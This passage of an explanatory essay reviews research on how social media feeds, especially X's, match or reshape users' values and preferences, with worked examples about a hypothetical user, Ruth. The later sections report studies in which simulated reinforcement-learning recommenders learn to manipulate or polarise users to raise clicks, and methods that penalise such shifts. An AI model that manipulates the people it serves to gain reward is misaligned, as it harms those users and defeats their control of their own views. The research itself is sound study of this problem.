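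Popular accounts of the study are more confident than the paper. The Fast Company article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but this isn't true of the likes and reposts in the table. In the paper, Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs causal tests and more data.

They have good reason to be cautious about this explanation. Nobody assigned users at random to reply more or less, or changed the weight on replies to see how feeds changed. The extension captured 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the explanation is based on about 65 replies. The weights are from 2023, and outsiders don't know which weights X was using in autumn 2024. Those were also the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when posts about borders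 and crime may have spread for reasons that had little to do with replies.

The same data allow another explanation. Across X, the posts that attracted the most engagement expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a model trained on everyone's behaviour could learn to promote those posts even to Democrats who don't argue with other users.

X didn't respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post on X. He confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), and that the company had known angry replies led people to see more of it. But he said "This is no longer true". According to him, X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends in July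 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

In the weights X published that August, a reply to a friend counts four times as much as any other reply (20 against 5). Bier's figure of 15 may be the amount X added to the 5. He gave no data for the fall in ragebait, but his admission is useful evidence for the loop because X can run experiments that outsiders can't. The admission doesn't show that the loop caused the mismatch with users' values or the gap between the parties. X has replaced its recommender since 2024, so the correlations describe an older system.

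### Accounts that never reply

One way to test the reply explanation is to study accounts that can't reply. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which combined details such as age, education and home city with a political type from the Pew Research Center's research on American voters. Each account followed people who suited its persona, then browsed For You and Following for about ten minutes, eight times a day. For each post, the model chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

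The researchers classified more than 200,000 showings of posts and calculated how much more often each kind appeared in For You than in Following.

| Kind of post | Share of Following | Change in For You | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
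| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

These are relative changes, so toxic posts rose from 3.9 per cent of the feed to about 5.4 per cent. That increase appeared only in the feeds of left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts increased about equally for left- and right-leaning accounts, which Morosini and colleagues take as a sign that X's ranking favoured such posts in general and wasn't simply matching them to people who agreed.

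The left-leaning accounts got more hostile feeds without ever writing an angry reply, so a personal habit of arguing can't be the only cause of the difference between the parties, though it could contribute. X can log when an account opens a thread to read the replies, and a left-leaning agent may have done this more often under posts its persona disliked. X's model also applies what it learns from other people to new accounts, so Ruth's arguments may affect what a stranger with similar politics sees.

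If Ruth's feed gets angrier over a year, her own tastes may have changed too. Studying agents avoids this complication because their personas never change. But the agents have no values to compare with their feeds, and nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's choices resemble those of the voters it imitates. The researchers also instructed it to act on at least one post in five, and every account was new. The For You feed included posts from strangers, unlike the set of posts that Epstein and colleagues studied, so the percentages measure the full effect of switching feeds.

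### How far readers agree about a post's values

The finding that X demotes caring depends on a language model's ability to identify caring in posts, which people also find hard. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate the values in 30 posts each, from a collection of 5,211 taken from real X feeds. Although the raters were trained and had to pass a short test first, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201.

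One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition. They disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility. Some read it as a reminder not to presume to know other people's lives, and others didn't.

The correlation overstates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If one reader marks only caring in a post and another marks only dependability, their correlation is slightly below zero, although the two values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle. Two readers who find no values in a post agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave such cases out.

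Without further training, GPT-4o matched a reader's ratings less closely than a random fellow reader did, with a correlation of 0.165. After the researchers trained it on the 600 posts that raters agreed about most, it reached 0.294, roughly as good as the average opinion of eight or more people. They then used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions to adjust its ratings for that reader, which raised the correlation to 0.334. The study of 715 users used this improved method, so its labels are about as good as anyone could get at the time.

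Caring, humility and dependability were among the values that raters disputed most. On a scale from 0 to 6, individual raters were on average 1.6 points away from the others' consensus on caring, compared with 0.65 for power over people, though part of that difference may only reflect how seldom power appears in posts. Random labelling mistakes would normally hide a pattern, so they are unlikely to have produced the demotion of caring, but a systematic mistake could have. If the model detected caring in gentle posts but missed it in angry ones, such as a furious defence of refugees, X would seem to demote caring whenever it promoted those angry posts.

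Ruth may also see different values in a post from those the model assigns to it. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they found it in a post. *Whose Values?* suggests that people may project their own values onto what they read. Whether a feed matches someone's values can therefore depend on who labels the posts.

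### What people say about single posts

Milli and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 participants, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, judged the emotions in each one, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

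The researchers reported differences between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers varied in the chronological feed. By common convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). But the ranked tweets also made people a little happier.

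Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. Overall, participants said they wanted tweets like those in the engagement-ranked feed slightly more than tweets like those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. For other tweets, the ranked feed did about as well as the chronological one or slightly better.

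This is compatible with the negative correlations from 2024. Ruth may like the jokes and holiday photos that X shows her, and say so, even though X gives low rankings to posts about people looking after one another.

Milli and colleagues then tested a feed based on people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

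That result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Ruth might welcome a civil post from an opponent if the pool contained one. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, they removed much of the animosity without showing people more from their own side. Still, Ziv Epstein, who led the 2024 study, shares the worry. He told 404 Media that feeds matched to users' values could become "value echo chambers".

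The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Each participant judged a feed from a single moment, so the study can't show whether years on Twitter had shaped which kinds of tweets they wanted.

### What people say about whole feeds

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 per cent prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44 per cent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent prefer chronological ones.

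Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report from late August on what is evidently the same poll, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. If so, the poll reflects a preference shift, meaning that the system itself changed what people want. But a single poll can't establish this, because the reversal would look the same if nobody had changed and people who enjoy algorithmic feeds simply spent more time on social media. Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so part of the reversal may come from frequent users being younger.

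The either-or question also exaggerates the conflict. In an older YouGov survey, *Social Media Preferences*, people rated each method separately. 76 per cent rated chronological display "good" and 48 per cent said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24 per cent must have approved of both. People can dislike the idea of "the algorithm" and still like many of the posts it selects. Milli's participants, who judged actual tweets, slightly favoured the ranked ones.

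People may like chronological feeds partly because they show posts from friends. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis of Instagram, Facebook, X, Bluesky and TikTok by the British think tank IPPR, found that fewer than one in five posts at the top of users' feeds came from people they knew, while more than a third came from people they didn't. The figures don't include users' values, so they can't show a mismatch between those values and the feed. But caring, in Schwartz's sense, is about the people close to you, and Ruth can't congratulate a friend on news she never sees.

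### Are words or behaviour the better guide?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and argue that they show people flattering themselves. Ruth tells a researcher that she values kindness, but she spends her evenings on quarrels. On this view, quarrels are what she wants, and a feed based on her answers would show her things she doesn't want.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how people engage with posts to what they say they want in a feed. American adults aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react to them. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but didn't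 engage with them any more.

The study can't show how common that gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people who had one, so they excluded four who didn't, and their results cover the remaining 20 who completed usable interviews. The difference they found between words and behaviour is therefore partly a result of whom they selected. They also told participants to react instinctively to the mock feed, while the coins required some thought, so the experiment compares quick reactions with considered ones at least as much as it compares behaviour with words.

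That distinction matters for the sceptic's argument because much behaviour is deliberate. In the 2024 study, people's stated values matched the accounts they followed, the posts they liked and, most closely, the posts they reposted. If stated values were only flattery, that behaviour should have contradicted them. The sceptic may answer that people also follow and repost to look good, since both are public. But that would not explain why replies, which are also public, matched stated values least.

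A user may also reply to a post because it offends something they value. Ruth replied to the quarrel because its cruelty annoyed her. Anyone who read her reply would learn that she cares about kindness, but X's ranking model only has a record that she replied. Her behaviour agrees with what she says she values, but the platform misinterprets it. How often this happens is unknown, because Epstein and colleagues labelled the posts that people replied to, not the replies.

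People's answers don't always flatter them, either. Milli's participants rejected hostility towards their own side but kept hostility towards their opponents, which they would not have done to impress a researcher. By contrast, Kim's participants chose reliable sources and a mix of political views when they designed a feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than random selections did. People may give more idealistic answers about what a feed should contain than about whether they want more tweets like the one in front of them, so a platform that wanted to follow its users' answers would still have to choose which question to ask.

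A 2023 experiment is the most direct attempt to compare actual and ideal preferences as guides for recommendations by their results. People enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more, but afterwards they thought their time less well spent and were less inclined to think that the company had their interests at heart. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* treats these results as a case for ideal preferences. A sceptic can object that those later judgements are also just answers to questions, and that Twitter's users spent more time on the site when it ranked their feeds by engagement. But someone can spend an extra hour on X and regret it, so time spent doesn't show which guide is better either. Economists have formal models of people whose impulses conflict with their considered choices, and for such people neither kind of evidence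 is simply wrong.

The choice matters in practice because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that feeds ranked by users' stated values differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. The sceptic's best evidence would be how long people look at a post when nobody can see them, because they don't do that to make an impression. Epstein and colleagues compared users' values with their likes, reposts and replies, but not with their viewing times. X predicts how long each user will spend on a post and already has a place in the feed for surveys, so it could make the comparison by asking some of those users what they value.

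## Mathematical models: when does a recommender gain by changing its user?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models social media users whose impulses conflict with their considered choices, to explain why people regret time they chose to spend on a platform. In the model, the platform sincerely tries to make its users happy but can only measure how long they stay. It can make them worse off even though their tastes stay fixed. In other models, the feed can also change users' tastes, and in some of them the system earns more by doing so.

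### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. A host who looks only at how much the guest ate will refill it either way, which would do no harm if the bowl held salad.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Posts are worth *v* on average to it until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each post also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which is worth *W*.

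A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

posts read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

When content is more moreish, the session lasts longer and the user benefits less. If the reflective self expects the benefit to be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

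Suppose that for Ruth *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* starts at 0.8.

| Content | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self (*p* = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer (*p* = 0, *q* = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (*p* = 1/2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate (*p* = 5/7) | 7.5 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform records a session of six posts, although Ruth gets twice as much out of one session as the other. If the platform can change only *p* and keeps whichever version produces the longest sessions, it will end up at the bottom row. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Any further increase in *p* makes Ruth quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to nothing, much as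 some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreish posts are often better posts too, so suppose *v* rises with *p* (*v* = 1.5 + *p*). As *p* rises, Ruth's benefit grows from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0, when she reads 6.2 posts, and then shrinks, reaching zero when she reads 11.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to 6.2 posts, and the platform can't locate that point from session lengths alone.

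Judging a ranking by retention, as Meta does, doesn't solve the problem, because in this model Ruth comes back whenever her expected benefit is above zero. A user who gains almost nothing therefore returns as reliably as one who gains a lot.

These proofs are about a hypothetical user who, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, can estimate how much a visit will benefit her. They also treat her reflective judgement as what she really wants, an assumption that someone who trusts behaviour over words would reject. In the model, a platform with good intentions and plenty of data on behaviour would still need other evidence, such as survey answers, to distinguish what users consume on impulse from what they value on reflection.

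### Planning six steps ahead

Now suppose that the feed can change Ruth's tastes. A recommender shows her one post at a time from two topics. Topic B is news from friends, and she clicks on each of these posts with probability 0.6, whatever she has seen before. Topic A is political quarrels. Her probability of clicking on one of these posts starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way to 1 each time she sees one, so it rises to 0.55, then 0.595, and so on.

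A system that maximises the next click shows B every time, and Ruth's tastes stay as they were. A system that maximises total clicks over several steps has to compare two sums. Showing B *n* times earns 0.6*n* clicks on average. Showing A *n* times earns

*n* − 5(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Over five steps, A gets 2.95 clicks and B gets 3.00, so the system still shows B. Over six steps, A gets 3.66 and B gets 3.60, so it shows quarrels at every step. Mixing the topics doesn't help, because each showing of A makes the next one more valuable. The first three quarrels get 0.155 fewer clicks than B would, and the next three get 0.212 more. By then, Ruth's probability of clicking on a quarrel has risen to 0.73.

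This system was instructed to collect clicks over six steps, not to change Ruth, but her taste partly determines how many it collects. Many systems also value later clicks less, multiplying their value by a factor γ for each step of delay. If the example continues indefinitely, showing A is the better choice as long as γ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

The one-step system can change Ruth too, though it never gives up a click to do so. If she sees three quarrels because of a big news story, her probability of clicking on the next one is 0.636, and the one-step system shows her only quarrels from then on.

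The result would change if repeated showings could never raise Ruth's interest in quarrels above 0.6, because the system would then never gain by showing them, however far ahead it planned. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of the result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step once the user has the second set, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

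Short-sighted recommenders can also cause harm. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less later. A one-step system's objective leaves out that later loss, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

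### What simulated recommenders learned to do

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train software to plan like this. The software tries actions and learns which lead to the largest total reward over time. Two groups of researchers have used simulations to test whether learning systems find the kind of gain in Ruth's example.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that were supposed to look only one step ahead. They point out that a recommender's click predictions can become more accurate because the recommender improves or because its users become easier to predict. The users can become easier to predict because their interests change, or because the unpredictable ones leave, in which case the average user changes but no individual does.

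The researchers first used very small test problems. In one, an action gained half a point immediately but lost a whole point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should take the half point, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, many learners passed up the half point and avoided the later loss. Each still learned only from its present reward, but the outer loop had selected for behavior that scored better over multiple rounds.

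Next they simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users visited more often if they liked the top article. The outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, systems with the outer loop caused more change than those without it only above 60 per cent accuracy, so the weaker learners had not learned to act on the incentive. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, stopped them from acting on the incentive in the small test problems but not in the news recommender.

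A company that tests many versions of a one-step ranker and keeps those that raise retention is running something like an outer loop by hand. Krueger and colleagues didn't study that case, and human engineers choose among far fewer versions. But their result means that we can't tell from a ranking formula with no planning in it, such as X's, whether the whole process favours systems that change users.

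In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied systems that plan explicitly. They drew a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks bring reward. The system never observes the opinions. If two students click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because politics interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs, the system has identical records for both. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes recommendations that it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

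In their simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users were of five types, from strong left to strong right. The researchers assumed, based on earlier research about polarisation, that seeing posts from the other side makes partisans more attached to their own. With partisan users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their side. In the second quarter it mostly showed them posts from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them posts from their own side, which they now clicked on more. It didn't do this with centrists, since it had no way to polarise them. The pattern also appeared with types of user that the system hadn't been trained on.

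In the six-step example, the system shows Ruth more of what she comes to like, but here it showed people what they disliked. So a list of what someone saw isn't enough to tell which way the system shifted their preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as well as the system that polarised people. This worries them further, because training produced a system that tampered with users even though a safer policy was almost as good. In this simulation at least, a company would have lost little by using the safer policy.

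Both studies built the influence into the simulated users. They show that learning systems can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but they don't show whether real feeds can change real people this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than any commercial recommender.

### Drift without a plan

Interests can also become extreme when the system doesn't plan ahead. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows the item. They call the process degenerate if that number moves arbitrarily far from its starting value.

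They proved that if a system keeps showing an item forever, interest in it will go to one extreme or the other under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that once interest is high or low enough, it keeps moving further in that direction on average. These conditions fit a person whose interest in a topic reinforces itself, but not one who tires of it. In the simplest version of the model, if each showing instead moves interest part of the way back to a stable level, interest settles at that level.

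The researchers also simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item rose when they clicked on it and fell when they were shown it but didn't click. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that knew which items would gain appeal most quickly, followed by one that knew the user's current interests perfectly, and then by two that had to learn those interests by trial and error. Even random recommendations produced a slow drift. In these simulations, more accurate knowledge of the user, which every platform wants, made interests drift faster.

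Jiang and colleagues recommend that systems keep trying items at random and keep adding new ones, at least in proportion to the time that passes. The constant supply of new posts on social media may not be enough, because an "item" in this model can also be a whole category. A thousand new quarrels may count as one item in a model of Ruth's interests.

In all these models the user simply reacts. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) instead model users who know that the feed influences them and choose how much of it to consume. By consuming less over time, these users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks, where users also influence one another.

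This is a formal argument that people can keep their own views without the platform's cooperation. But it depends on their noticing the influence, and Epstein and colleagues found that X's users overestimated how well the posts it promoted matched their values. It also leaves users to protect their own views. Ruth can do this by reading less, but she then misses some posts she would have been glad to see.

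### Do deployed systems plan ahead?

The six-step incentive matters only if companies use systems that look far enough ahead. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, reports that large recommenders commonly prioritise immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" at that scale. A planning system has to choose among hundreds of millions of items, and converting an existing recommender is expensive and risky.

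RecoMind plans within a single session and was tested on a video streaming platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent, and session depth rose by 4.71 per cent among sessions with at least ten interactions. RecoMind trained on a simulated user, which was the existing one-step prediction model, and each training run ended when that user left. It might therefore learn to build up an interest within a session, but it could not learn that a new taste would increase viewing a month later.

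Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a less direct method, also from Pinterest. The company wants people to come back, but return visits are infrequent, delayed and hard to attribute to any one post, so the engineers looked for early signs that people would return. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4 per cent of them go on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving posts and following a chain of related ones tended to come before that change, but light browsing across many topics did not, once the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

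They then gave each recommended post credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed it in the same session, with less credit for later ones. Engagement and retention rose in A/B tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. The system doesn't model how tastes change, but a post that draws someone into a new interest gets credit for what the person does next, so the system has a weak form of the incentive in Ruth's example.

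*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that aims to maximise the long-run value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. Kuaishou gave it to a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The company considers even that retention gain highly significant because it amounts to millions of extra active users.

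Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) say in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that YouTube and Meta have also worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation. So some large platforms optimize for outcomes beyond the next click, though the two Pinterest systems optimize mainly for outcomes within the session. Pinterest and Kuaishou report gains in engagement and retention, which could come from changing people's tastes or from serving their existing tastes better.

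### Predicting a shift and penalising it

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The researchers train a neural network on records of which posts a system offered people and which ones they chose. The network learns to infer each person's preferences and how those preferences respond to what the person sees. The researchers can then use it to predict how users' preferences would change under a different recommender.

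To decide which changes to flag, the researchers name two paths for a user's preferences that they trust. In one, she keeps her initial preferences. In the other, she develops the preferences she would have had if the feed had shown her posts at random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. They ask how much she would have valued her choices if her preferences had followed each path. If Ruth ends up enjoying posts that she would not have liked on either path, the recommender gets a bad score. Training can also use these scores, so that the system loses reward for moving people away from the trusted paths.

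The results all come from simulated users whose preferences tend to move towards whatever the feed can easily satisfy. The researchers designed the simulation so that a planning system would gain by changing users' preferences. Without a penalty, that system scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 when they judged the same choices by users' original preferences. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by original preferences. An ordinary one-step system scored 5.71 and 1.99 on the same two measures.

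With the penalty, engagement is 5.28, about 30 per cent below the unpenalised planner's and about 8 per cent below the one-step system's. The paper calls the loss slight, but few companies would willingly accept a 30 per cent drop. The higher score on original preferences is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalty rewarded the system for raising that score.

In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the true rules of preference change with rules the network had learned. The method still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, giving 7.17 when the correct figure was 3.36. A company that used the method to decide whether a recommender was safe might therefore approve one that wasn't.

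The network also needs an assumption about how people choose in order to infer their preferences from clicks. The researchers used a standard formula in which people are more likely to choose posts they value more. If many of Ruth's clicks come from her impulsive self, the method would mistake impulsive habits for her preferences. A random feed is also an odd stand-in for a life without recommendations, because it would influence her too.

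### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Someone who knew exactly how a feed would change Ruth would still have to decide whether the change is good for her. In the six-step example, the answer depends on which of her preferences count. Each figure in this table is the total value of six posts, where a post's value is assumed to be the probability that Ruth clicks on it.

| Preferences used | Six quarrels (A) | Six posts from friends (B) | Better plan |
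|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 3.00 | 3.60 | B |
| Those she has at each moment | 3.66 | 3.60 | A |
| Those she has at the end | 4.41 | 3.60 | A |
| Those she would have had with a random feed | 3.35 | 3.60 | B |

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight standards of this kind and finds that each goes wrong in at least one case. The argument is theoretical and uses invented people, such as Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted, he rates each further one at +100.

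If each recommendation is judged by what Bob wants when he receives it, the system gains by converting him as long as it plans at least three steps ahead, because two good ratings outweigh the first bad one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement use this standard without anyone having chosen it, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

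People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to use the preferences they end up with. But a system that uses those preferences can do anything to a user as long as she approves in the end. Such a system gains by converting Bob even if it looks only one step ahead. Three quarrels would change Ruth's preferences enough that her new preferences would justify the quarrels.

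Judging by Ruth's initial preferences would protect her from this, but it could also trap users in the preferences they start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on the first day, the best plan by his initial preferences is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he begins to have doubts. This standard can also allow harmful change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it and rate every day at −10. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

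**Preferences without the system.** This counterfactual standard lets people change as they would have anyway. It excludes any improvement the system itself could cause, so it would count against a good teacher. It also doesn't help Derek, whose ambition might have lasted without interference. The result depends on what "without the system" means. With a random feed, Ruth's probability of clicking on a quarrel would reach 0.61 by the sixth step, so a recommender following this standard would by then show her one. With no feed at all, the probability would stay at 0.5.

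The other four standards avoid choosing among these or restrict what the system may do. One forbids any departure from the way preferences would have changed without the system. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable plan. Another has the system plan only one step ahead, which permits clickbait. A third treats one set of preferences as correct, a choice that someone then has to defend.

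The last requires every version of the user, before and after the change, to find the system at least as good as having no system. No version of Ruth could then complain that the system had made things worse. But Bob's two versions disagree so completely that the system could do nothing for him either.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers in Bob's example could fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. The mathematics therefore doesn't always distinguish corrupting someone from educating them. The model also cannot directly record what a person thinks of a change in their preferences. Ruth might enjoy quarrels more each month and still wish she didn't, and that wish seems at least as relevant as any figure in the table.

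Researchers can judge a feed by more than one standard. If Ruth's earlier, later and counterfactual preferences all favour a feed, the case for it is fairly strong. If her later self approves but her earlier self would have objected, researchers can't settle the question from the numbers alone and would want to know how the change came about.

### What click logs can't show

In all these models, the user's preferences are known. But a real platform has to infer them from behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose Ruth clicked on 20 political quarrels in January and 40 in June. Each row of this table describes a case that would produce those totals.

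| What happened | Quarrels shown in January | Quarrels shown in June | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 50 | 50 | Rose from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| The feed narrowed | 50 | 100 | 0.4 in both months |
| The system chose better | 50, half about her town | 50, all about her town | 0.8 if about her town, otherwise 0 |

If the platform also recorded every post it showed her, researchers could tell whether the second explanation is correct. Without that record, they can't tell why she didn't click on a post. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) explains that a missing click may mean that a user disliked an item or never saw it.

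Telling the first explanation from the third is harder. Researchers would need to know how Ruth would have reacted in January to the posts she saw in June, but nobody showed them to her in January. The third explanation is realistic. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models viewers whose tastes never change. They watch more only because a more precise recommender points them to the title that suits them best instead of a popular default.

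If a platform chooses some posts at random and logs the probability of each choice, researchers can compare people who saw a post with similar people who could have seen it but didn't. This helps measure the effect of a single post, but it doesn't by itself show that a lasting rise in clicks reflects a lasting change in taste.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how easily a change in the recommender can be mistaken for a change in users' tastes. This 2026 field experiment gave users extra content of one kind for about a week, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes the rise to the recommender, which trained on users' reactions during the campaign and changed what it showed them afterwards.

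A fourth explanation is that Ruth is finding out what she liked all along. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their own fixed preferences from what they consume. They learn well if their experience is varied. If a feed always shows Ruth quarrels about her own town, she can't tell whether she likes quarrels or local news, and her opinion of each may fluctuate as though her tastes were changing. In this model, a feed can mislead her about her tastes without changing them.

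Asking people what they want helps only if the platform records when they said it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analysed six months of data from a news app that recorded users' stated preferences separately from the articles it recommended and the ones they opened. Users could edit their preferences at any time, but the app stored only the latest version. If a user's stated interest in politics matched what she read, the researchers couldn't tell which had come first.

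Randomly assigning people to different feeds would avoid much of this problem, especially if everyone saw the same posts at the end. But researchers still couldn't tell from that test whether Ruth had acquired a taste for quarrels or discovered one she already had. They would have to ask her how it happened.

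## Laboratory studies and interviews: how recommendations change what people say about themselves

If researchers ask Ruth how she came to like quarrels, her answer may depend on what the feed has led her to believe about herself. Experiments since 2003 have found that people's film ratings, their descriptions of their own character and the anger they express in public can shift towards what a system shows or rewards.

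### Rating a film after seeing the prediction

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, predicts how many stars each member will give a film. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), the Minnesota group tested whether altering some of those predictions would change members' own ratings. When people re-rated films without seeing a prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the site showed a prediction one point above or below that rating, their new rating tended to move in the same direction. Some people changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*. Altered predictions also shifted people's ratings of films they had never rated before.

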